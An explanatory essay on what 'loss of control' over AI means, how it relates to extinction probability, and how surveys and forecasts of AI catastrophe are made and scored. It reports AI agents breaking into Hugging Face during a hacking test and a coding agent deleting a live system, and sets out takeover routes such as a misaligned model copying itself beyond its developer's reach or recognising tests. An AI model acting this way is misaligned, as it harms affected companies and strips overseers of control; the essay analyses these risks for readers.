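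The bands are useful, but the evidence behind them is thin. Stix and colleagues had no separate data for persistence, so they used the same cost estimate on both axes. Their chart therefore can't show a harm that is mild but permanent, or severe but brief. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion, so none of them illustrates a deviation. Four end in extinction, and Stix and colleagues suspect that this share is too high, because the cost of extinction is unusually easy to calculate. They also leave out human disempowerment as too uncertain. A world in which people survive indefinitely but have no say in their future has no clear place on the scale.

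Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers on the subject seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not guaranteed, and to achieve them reliably. They say this requires four things. Suppose a town that wants clean water has handed its waterworks to software. The townspeople must be able to set that goal and change it. They need a control loop, in which sensors test the water, someone or something decides what to do, and valves and pumps carry out the decision. The system needs what the paper calls requisite variety, which here means enough pumps and reserves to cope with a drought or a burst main. Finally, the goals of everyone involved must be sufficiently aligned, so a contractor who cares only about cutting costs is a danger.

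If the software crashes and nobody remembers how to work the valves by hand, the town has lost control of its water, although no machine has gained control. On this definition, control is also a matter of degree, and one group may have it while another does not. This definition considers what people want from the world, which the other definitions leave out. But people fail to achieve some goal every day, so we can infer almost nothing about extinction from a probability of "losing control" in this sense unless we know who loses control of what.

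| Definition | Must the loss be permanent? | Must the harm be severe? | Must the AI intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, 2025 | Nearly: no clear path back | No | No |
| Safety Report, 2026 | Nearly: the way back is extremely costly or does not exist | No, though its chapter concentrates on severe scenarios | No, though its chapter covers only systems that undermine control |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Only through the general test for systemic risks | No |
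| Apollo: deviation | No | No | No |
| Apollo: bounded loss | No | Yes | No |
| Apollo: strict loss | Yes | Yes, to the maximum | No |
| Chin and colleagues | No | No | No |

Every entry in the last column is "no", which may surprise readers who picture a hostile machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does require a "propensity" to undermine control, but that describes how a system behaves. A system could have this propensity because a person instructed it to resist oversight, or because its training went wrong.

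### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision.) The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking abilities. About a week later, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

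Under the EU Code's wording, the incident looks like a loss of control, since OpenAI was evidently not directing its agents reliably. It doesn't meet either version in the Safety Report, because OpenAI could act against the agents once it had identified them. This arguably holds even for the week when OpenAI hadn't yet traced the attack, since a clear path to regaining control can exist before anyone looks for it. On Apollo's scale, the incident was a deviation if the damage stayed below about $1.4 billion and the agents were fairly easy to contain, and a bounded loss otherwise. In the terms of Chin and colleagues, Hugging Face failed to keep intruders out and OpenAI failed to keep a test within its limits, while humanity as a whole lost very little.

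An American bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues also quote, has an even broader definition. One of its alternatives is a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". That describes the break-in well, but the definition ends with a phrase about harm to humanity that may apply to every alternative or only to the last.

A few weeks before the break-in, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues wrote in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) that there were no confirmed real-world incidents against which to check their models of loss of control. They also described a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that, in December 2025, deleted and rebuilt a live system while trying to fix a routine bug, causing a 13-hour outage. They treat this as an example of how a loss of control might begin, though under a looser definition it would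 already count as one.

The break-in should probably raise a forecaster's probability of a serious loss of control. The 2026 Safety Report, published in February, found only rudimentary forms of the relevant abilities in laboratory settings, and concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control in the strong sense. A break-in at a real company is evidence that these abilities have since advanced. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen after a permanent loss of control, because it did not lead to one.

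### Neither sufficient nor necessary

Loss of control would guarantee extinction only if P(extinction | loss of control) were 1. People could lose control and survive in at least three ways.

People who lose control of an AI system may regain it. The EU Code and Apollo's two lower bands explicitly allow for this, and even the 2026 Safety Report includes cases in which recovery is extremely costly but possible.

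An uncontrolled system may also be unable to cause human extinction, or may never do anything that would kill everyone. Computer viruses have spread for decades in ways that nobody can fully reverse, and the internet still works. Killing everyone is far harder than killing a great many people. A disaster that killed 99.9% of the world's population would leave about eight million survivors.

People may also survive a loss of control and live under systems they can't control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the 2026 Safety Report's definition because it picks out scenarios that pose a catastrophic or existential risk. A footnote adds that a loss of control people cannot reverse "will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe". The two statements are consistent because a scenario can carry a risk of extinction without ending in it. According to the footnote, the expected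 futures range from dystopia to humanity's complete marginalisation, and last indefinitely.

Wild animals are a rough comparison, since they have no say in what people do with their habitats, and some species have died out while many others survive. Chin and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Bales that describes three forms of disempowerment. AI systems might actively exercise power over people, undermine people's ability to get what they want, or play the key role in deciding humanity's future. None of these is the same as death, though any could make death harder to prevent.

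Loss of control is not necessary for extinction either, because deliberate misuse is enough to put P(extinction | no loss of control) above 0. For example, a small group that wants everybody dead could use an AI to help design a pathogen and plan its release. The AI would never deceive them or resist an instruction, and they could switch it off at any moment.

In the sense used by Chin and colleagues, humanity has lost control here even though the group hasn't, since billions of people want to stay alive and can't. But the case calls for different precautions. A reliable off switch doesn't protect people when the murderers control it, and better methods of making AI follow its user's intentions might even help them.

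### Routes to extinction

In a sudden takeover, a misaligned system, meaning one whose behaviour conflicts with what people intend, escapes oversight quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for an active loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a setting that gives the system an opportunity. With the later steps added, the route looks like this:

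1. A developer builds a system that can evade oversight, plan over long periods and resist attempts to stop it.
2. Training leaves it with a goal that nobody intended.
3. People give it access to important networks or equipment, or it acquires that access itself.
4. It puts itself beyond reach, for instance by copying itself to computers that its developer doesn't control.
5. What it does next kills everyone, and nobody manages to prevent this.

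The second step already happens on a small scale. In one experiment the Report describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to go to that location, while its trainers thought it was learning to fetch the coin.

Developers can look for the first three steps in advance by testing a model's abilities and behaviour and by checking what it has permission to do. But the Report notes that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. The first three steps are also the easiest to undo, because a company can retrain a model or withdraw its access. Undoing the fourth step requires finding and shutting down every copy, and the fifth cannot be undone. Loss of control happens at step four,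 so someone who gives a probability for it has not given one for step five.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require an AI to escape or any single system to be misaligned. Kulveit and colleagues, who described it in 2025, argue that the economy, culture and states could each stop serving human preferences because of the incentives AI creates. People would end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", in the words Chin and colleagues quote. In a simple version, firms and governments give more and more work to AI because it is cheaper or better. They then depend less on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have less reason to look after them. People lose the influence they would need to change course. They would go extinct only if they also lost something they can't live without, such as food, or stopped having enough children.

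The early steps are visible in employment figures and public contracts. Bollinger and colleagues point to a subtler sign. As AI agents prove useful, the people supervising them check their work less carefully and gradually give up decisions they never meant to hand over. Unlike a takeover, this route has no obvious last moment to act. The changes are reversible in principle, since a firm can hire people again. But a firm that does so alone may lose to its competitors, and a public that has lost most of its influence will find it hard to make all firms do so together.

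The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, which are close to the sudden takeover, from accumulative ones. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues summarise the accumulative kind as a slow build-up of AI-caused threats and weaknesses until some trigger causes loss of control. It therefore begins like gradual disempowerment but ends abruptly. People can see and repair many of the weaknesses early, but the trigger may come without warning, just as foresters can measure how dry a forest is and clear the undergrowth but can't say which spark will start a fire. This makes the date of such a catastrophe harder to forecast than the danger itself.

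### Who intends to kill

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman instead sort scenarios by who, if anyone, intends to kill. Omnicide is their term for an event that kills all or almost all humans. They illustrate each of five classes with a story and stress that none of the events is inevitable. The last two columns of the table are inferences from those stories.

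| Who intends to kill | What happens | Who controls the AI as people die? | Early sign | When does it become hard to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over work and politics, solar panels and machinery replace farmland, and people starve | No group of humans with enough power to save the rest | Humans become a minority of consumers and voters | When people lose the power to protect farming |
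| States | Automated drone fleets answer each border violation with a bigger attack | Leaders set the rules but can't stop the escalation | Governments program retaliation into their drones | When the attacks outrun diplomacy |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting governments releases pathogens and keeps the vaccine for its staff | The company | Robotics companies build up their own armed fleets | When the company releases the pathogens |
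| Individuals | Small groups rehearse a global attack in simulated worlds and then carry it out | The attackers | People talk openly of wanting to destroy humanity | When the attack begins |
| AI systems | Two AI systems seize the internet and many robots, win a war and later destroy the survivors | No human | An AI bribes an employee to steal another system | When the machines no longer need people |

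Critch and Tsimerman put each scenario into the first class it matches, so that none counts twice. An omnicide counts as intentional if someone meant to kill some people, even if nobody meant to kill everyone. The company in the third story, for example, hoped to bargain with its vaccine. Critch and Tsimerman say that the five classes cover every possible omnicide. This seems right, but it follows from how they defined the classes and gives no information about how probable any class is.

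The classes don't match extinction exactly, though. Critch and Tsimerman's "omnicide" excludes falling birth rates, which could end humanity without anybody being killed. It also includes events that kill almost everyone, even though the survivors might recover.

In two of the five stories, the deaths result from misuse, and the people responsible control their AI throughout. The drone war is less clear, because the machines follow rules that people wrote, but the leaders can't call them off. In the last story, the AI systems win the war, and the remaining humans live in comfort for a while before the systems turn them into building materials. During that interval, humanity has lost control but is not extinct. If a forecast period ended then, a prediction of loss of control would be right, but a prediction of extinction would be wrong.

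### From the probability of one to the probability of the other

Let L stand for loss of control and E for extinction, both within the same period. Extinction can follow a loss of control or happen without one, so its total probability is

P(E) = P(L) × P(E | L) + P(not L) × P(E | not L).

Suppose that a researcher gives the following probabilities, all of them invented. The chance of losing control is 20%. If people lose control, the chance of extinction is 25%, and if they don't, it is 1%. Then

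P(E) = 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.05 + 0.008 = 5.8%.

Suppose a researcher estimates a 20% chance that people lose control, a 25% chance of extinction if they do, and a 1% chance of extinction if they don't. In 1,000 worlds that match these estimates, people die out in 50 of the 200 where they lose control and in 8 of the 800 where they keep it, so the overall chance of extinction is 5.8%. A newspaper that reported the 20% as the chance of extinction would overstate it more than threefold. Reporting the 25% without saying that it assumes loss of control would overstate it more than fourfold.

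The probability of existential catastrophe is also easy to confuse with these figures. Suppose that, of the 150 worlds where people lose control and survive, they regain control in 90 and never regain it in 60. If a permanent loss of control counts as an existential catastrophe, and nothing else goes permanently wrong, existential catastrophes occur in 50 + 60 + 8 = 118 worlds, or 11.8%. The researcher would give this figure in a survey that covers extinction and disempowerment in one question. She could truthfully answer 20%, 11.8% or 5.8%, depending on whether the question was about losing control, an existential catastrophe or extinction.

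The definition of loss of control also changes P(L) and P(E | L). Suppose she adopts a definition so broad that the Hugging Face break-in satisfies it. Loss of control has then already happened, so P(L) is 100%. Her view of the future hasn't changed, and extinction still occurs in 58 of the 1,000 worlds, so P(E | L) must fall from 25% to 5.8%. Multiplying the 100% from the broad definition by the 25% from the narrow one would be a serious mistake, because it gives a 25% chance of extinction that she doesn't believe in.

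In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) avoids some of this trouble by stating at the start that "x-risk", usually short for existential risk, will mean only the risk that AI causes human extinction. He then observes that if mathematicians could reduce its probability by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, which is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk. On the researcher's invented figures, lowering the probability of losing control by 0.1 points would lower the probability of extinction by only 0.1 × (0.25 − 0.01) = 0.024 points, saving about two million expected lives. Even this assumes that a world saved from losing control would become as safe as the worlds that were never going to lose it.

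## Where estimates of AI catastrophe come from and what they rest on

Published probabilities of AI catastrophe come almost entirely from asking people what they think and, more recently, from asking AI systems. Group medians range from far below 1% to 25%, and some individuals give much higher figures.

### The main estimates

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For its 2023 survey it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. The survey asked roughly half of the respondents how probable it is that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but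 did not publish the results until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the median had risen to 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

The mean is higher than the median because a few large answers pull it up. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. Either is a fair summary, but if the 18% in "researchers say 18%" is a mean, more than half of them probably said less.

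The Forecasting Research Institute took a slower approach in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 superforecasters and experts worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. Hadshar and the institute published their AI forecasts in a co-written post. The superforecasters' medians match the figures in The Irish Times.

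In February 2026, organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees, who were leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields, to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the range was 5% to 95%.

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which began in 2026, uses AI systems to make its forecasts. The *Financial Times* columnist Harford reports that these systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

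| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | None | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% |
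| AI forecasting systems, 2026 | AI kills about a tenth of humanity | By 2050 | Under 5% |

The safety leaders' 25% is about 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but the two groups answered different questions. The leaders' question included disempowerment and did not require AI to be the cause. One leader put extinction below 10% and considered permanent disempowerment a much greater danger. For extinction from any cause by 2100, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives XPT medians of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. A large gap remains, and some of it must come from differences between the respondents, since people who think the risk is negligible seldom become leaders in reducing it.

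### Outcome, period and respondents

The XPT makes it possible to change one thing at a time, because the same groups forecast two outcomes at three dates.

| AI-caused outcome | Respondents | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
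| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters' median for catastrophe by 2100 is between five and six times their median for extinction, and the AI experts' is four times theirs. The experts' median for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The date makes the largest difference. The superforecasters' figure for extinction by 2100 is 3,800 times their figure for 2030, and the experts' is 150 times theirs. AI Impacts' main question, however, doesn't specify a date.

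Individuals often leave out the same details. The 2026 paper *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* reports two examples. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. We can't tell which of them is more pessimistic overall without knowing how likely Williams thinks that condition is.

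A loose definition of catastrophe can also produce an alarming figure. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by that date at 0.01%. But the experts' definition included any event with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A cyberattack that cost banks more than $100 billion would therefore count even if nobody died. The study's report, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adds that experts rated the likelihood of a risk only if it was in their own field.

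Some of the disagreement is real, however. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked through their differences together. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the discussions narrowed this gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point. Yet when the groups considered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a major fall in population or very low well-being, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The sceptics apparently thought AI might turn out badly, but mostly doubted that the worst would happen this century.

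The superforecasters and experts disagree mainly about what would happen after powerful AI arrives, where there is least evidence, rather than about whether it will arrive. After the XPT, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, exists by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters', and it was still six times as high under this assumption.

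### How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts randomly assigned each 2023 respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The general version is quoted above. The loss-of-control version covers the same outcome, but only if it results from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third adds a 100-year limit to the general version.

Every catastrophe that counts under the loss-of-control version also counts under the general one, so the loss-of-control outcome can't be more probable. But 51% of the researchers who saw the loss-of-control version gave it at least 10%, compared with 47% for the general version, which put the medians at 10% and 5%. Each researcher saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group's answers are inconsistent. People find an outcome more likely when they can picture how it would happen, and perhaps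 the mention of losing control helped them do that.

The difference between medians of 5% and 10% looks larger than it is. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. Here, a shift of four respondents in every hundred was enough. Chance alone would produce a shift that large between samples of this size (1,321 and 661) roughly one time in ten. But AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists the same pattern of medians for 2022, so the difference is probably not just chance.

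The apparent doubling of the risk between 2023 and 2024 deserves similar caution. With all three versions combined, the share of researchers who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%. This is a shift towards pessimism, but a much smaller one than if every researcher had doubled their estimate.

Questions about timing show a much larger effect. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. They are 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. In the 2024 round, the gap was still 56 years.

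The most extreme result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. According to AI Impacts, researchers gave a group of people examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the usual ones. A millionfold reduction would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

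This could mean that people who say "5%" often just mean "small". But the test changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which affected the answers. The lightning example may also have made the answers too low, since the number of people lightning kills each year has no bearing on what AI will do. AI Impacts doubts that the effect explains its own results. A researcher who thought the chance was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, which would be an odd way to express a minuscule chance. And if reflection corrected the mistake, those who had thought a lot about the subject should have given lower numbers, but theirs were similar or slightly higher. These are good reasons to think AI researchers mean something like what they say, but they don't show that the researchers' estimates are right.

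### Who answers, and what they assume

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that people will one day build machines that can outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thought that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

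He is right that the answers to those questions are conditional, but the three extinction questions did not include the assumption. A separate question did, and it asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Only 38% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, a smaller share than for any of the three extinction questions. If the assumption had inflated the results, we would expect a larger share. However, having to divide the probability among five outcomes may have lowered respondents' estimates.

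Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. This complaint is harder to answer, and nobody required respondents to justify their figures. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, objected that the questions don't specify how AI would cause extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is still important to know whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern. That is a more modest purpose than measuring the risk, and the survey serves it fairly well by providing evidence against the claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction.

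Worried researchers may also be more likely to answer. About 15% of those invited took part in 2023, and 10% in 2024. AI Impacts tries to limit this bias by not mentioning extinction in the invitation and by paying people to respond. It also looked at researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so the 2023 result can't be due to AI safety enthusiasts. The survey may also have missed some worried people. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts recruits from.

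*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the general question. The figure in the title equals the human median from the 2024 round, but it is weak confirmation. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about p(doom), so their agreement with people is hardly independent evidence.

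### No count, no theory and no track record

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, considers how a forecaster might persuade a skeptic to accept a probability.

One way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to count similar events. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

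A forecaster could also rely on a theory. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. We have no comparable theory of how AI will progress and how governments will respond.

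That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which others might trust if it had a good record. But skill at predicting elections may not carry over to such a different kind of event. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that forecasters disagree widely. In the XPT, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to see on the graph.

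They suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause. They acknowledge biases in the other direction but don't examine them, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. That rule is reasonable in a debate about restrictions, but without examining those biases, their essay can't establish whether the estimates are too high on balance.

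The tournament's way of rewarding forecasts for distant years is also open to doubt. Since nobody could wait until 2100, the institute used what it calls reciprocal scoring, asking participants to predict one another's answers and rewarding those who came closest. The fifth of superforecasters who did this best had a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the best fifth of the AI experts, only five people, had 0.24%. Better forecasters may see less danger, but Hadshar notes that the superforecasters outscored the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. Narayanan and Kapoor add that, now the medians are public, participants in a future tournament could score well by staying near them. The forecasts might then converge even if nobody had learned anything about AI.

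AI as Normal Technology reposted the essay in autumn 2026. In a new introduction, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the latest estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They add that they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, and that they favour numerical forecasts in general. Narayanan advises the LEAP survey.

### Why people give numbers anyway

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to the original essay soon after it appeared with *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024). She argues that probabilities let us see who predicts AI progress well, and that they complement scenarios and verbal predictions. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave rise to the term "superforecaster", had found that many experts were too vague for anyone to hold them to account. If an economist says that a country "may soon" face a currency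 crisis, for example, no later event can prove her wrong.

Vague wording can also hide disagreement. All 59 safety leaders could sign a sentence saying the risk is serious, including the one who gave 5% and the one who gave 95%. Those two should probably disagree about whether to stop building AI tomorrow, and they can discover this quickly by comparing their numbers, even inaccurate ones, as long as they are honest. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, praise the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* for being blunt and avoiding numbers, although they strongly disagree with it.

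Grace makes a different argument in AI Impacts' FAQ, which is that policy decisions already depend on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone states them. Suppose a government rejects a $1 billion precaution that would certainly prevent a $1 trillion disaster. If money is all that matters, it has acted as though the disaster were less than 0.1% likely, even if its officials never discussed a probability.

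Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that officials don't need the probability, only policies that do some good whether it is high or low. This works well for cheap precautions, such as better security at AI companies. It helps less with expensive ones, such as a halt to AI development, which may be worthwhile at 10% and foolish at one in 20 million. They also seem overconfident when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a claim about a probability. One reader made much the same objection in a comment on the essay, writing that uncertainty cuts both ways.

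The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor, saying that there is "no rational basis" for concern about AI becoming smarter than people, since nobody can specify how a machine would build such an AI. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that this reasoning would rule out concern about any technology that nobody has invented yet. In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of drawing power from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The example shows that the lack of a working method is poor evidence that a technology is impossible. It doesn't show that AI will become dangerous, and plenty of other predicted inventions never arrived. Häggström's reply doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because they reject probability estimates as a basis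 for policy and don't claim that the risk is zero.

Even unreliable estimates might be useful if researchers collect them the same way for many years. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute makes this case in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, comparing such estimates with surveys that have recorded economists' inflation forecasts since the 1960s. If a group's answers are always three times too high, their trend can still show how opinion is changing. This works only if the bias stays the same and the group does not change much.

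### Scoring forecasts of rare events

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook tries to get around the lack of a track record by including smaller disasters, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Some of these may happen within a few years, so researchers can check the forecasts. Harford thinks we might well learn something from them about the larger risks too.

Small AI disasters are informative about large ones only to the extent that the two are alike. Small asteroid impacts are informative because the same physics governs impacts of every size. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal warns that deaths caused by today's AI would probably suggest a tiny risk of extinction, but only from today's AI. The systems people worry about do not exist yet. A good record on small disasters would be a reason to trust a forecaster somewhat more, but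 it would not show that her estimate of extinction risk is right.

Forecasts of rare events are also hard to score. Two common methods are the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, and the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always knows the true probability. G does too, but never forecasts below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of the better score with the logarithmic method, and about a trillion with the Brier method. They conclude that nobody could detect G's mistake in practice.

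Those numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, and luck in which events they get outweighs the small difference in skill. If they forecast the same events, much of that luck cancels out, and a similar calculation gives about 100,000 forecasts for either score. If every event also has a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 forecasts are enough. A tournament could conceivably ask 1,000 questions about rare events, though it would have to find that many with clear answers and wait for those answers.

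With fewer questions, we might not see any of the events happen. The chance that none of *n* independent events of probability *p* happens is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as with a repeated yearly risk.

| True probability of each event | No event in 100 questions | No event in 300 questions | No event in 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

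Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 possible disasters a 1% chance, another gives each 0.1%, and none happens. If the disasters are independent, the chance of this result is 37% if the first forecaster is right and 90% if the second is. The result therefore favours the lower forecast by a factor of about 2.5. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the second about a 71% chance, which is far from conclusive. Disasters involving AI may also share causes, such as a flaw in one widely used model, which would make the result weaker evidence.

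The XPT forecasts for 2030 will be among the first that anyone can check. The superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe by then a 0.01% chance, and the AI experts gave it 0.35%, 35 times as much. If no such catastrophe happens by 2030, the superforecasters will have given the actual outcome a 99.99% chance and the experts 99.65%, so the result would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003.

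## What hearers understand by probability words

Hubinger gave a percentage, but Coxon wrote only that AI "could" kill everyone. Like Coxon, most people who issue warnings use words rather than numbers. Psychologists call expressions such as "unlikely", "a small chance" and "possible" verbal probabilities. Hearers often take them to mean something quite different from what the speaker meant.

### "A serious possibility"

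In March 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the CIA officials responsible for the estimate, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days after it appeared what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the other man, who had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%, so they disagreed even about whether an attack was more likely than not.

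Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart of five phrases. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" 75% (±12), "chances about even" 50% (±10), "probably not" 30% (±10) and "almost certainly not" 7% (±5). Taken literally, the chart has no phrase for 15%. Kent deliberately left out "possible", which he wanted analysts to save for important events whose odds they couldn't estimate. He also wanted them never to strengthen or weaken the word with an adjective, as they had in "serious possibility".

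Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought he was giving language a false precision. They also argued, and he admitted, that many readers are poets too, so a writer may choose "probable" with great care without anyone noticing. Kent gave up on getting the chart into the estimates. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on what "probable" and a few equivalents meant, but much disagreement about other expressions.

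Official scales came later. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has one, and American intelligence analysts must use the terms in *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

| ICD 203 | Range | IPCC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% |
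| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | Under 10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | Under 33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | Over 66% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | Over 90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | Over 99% |

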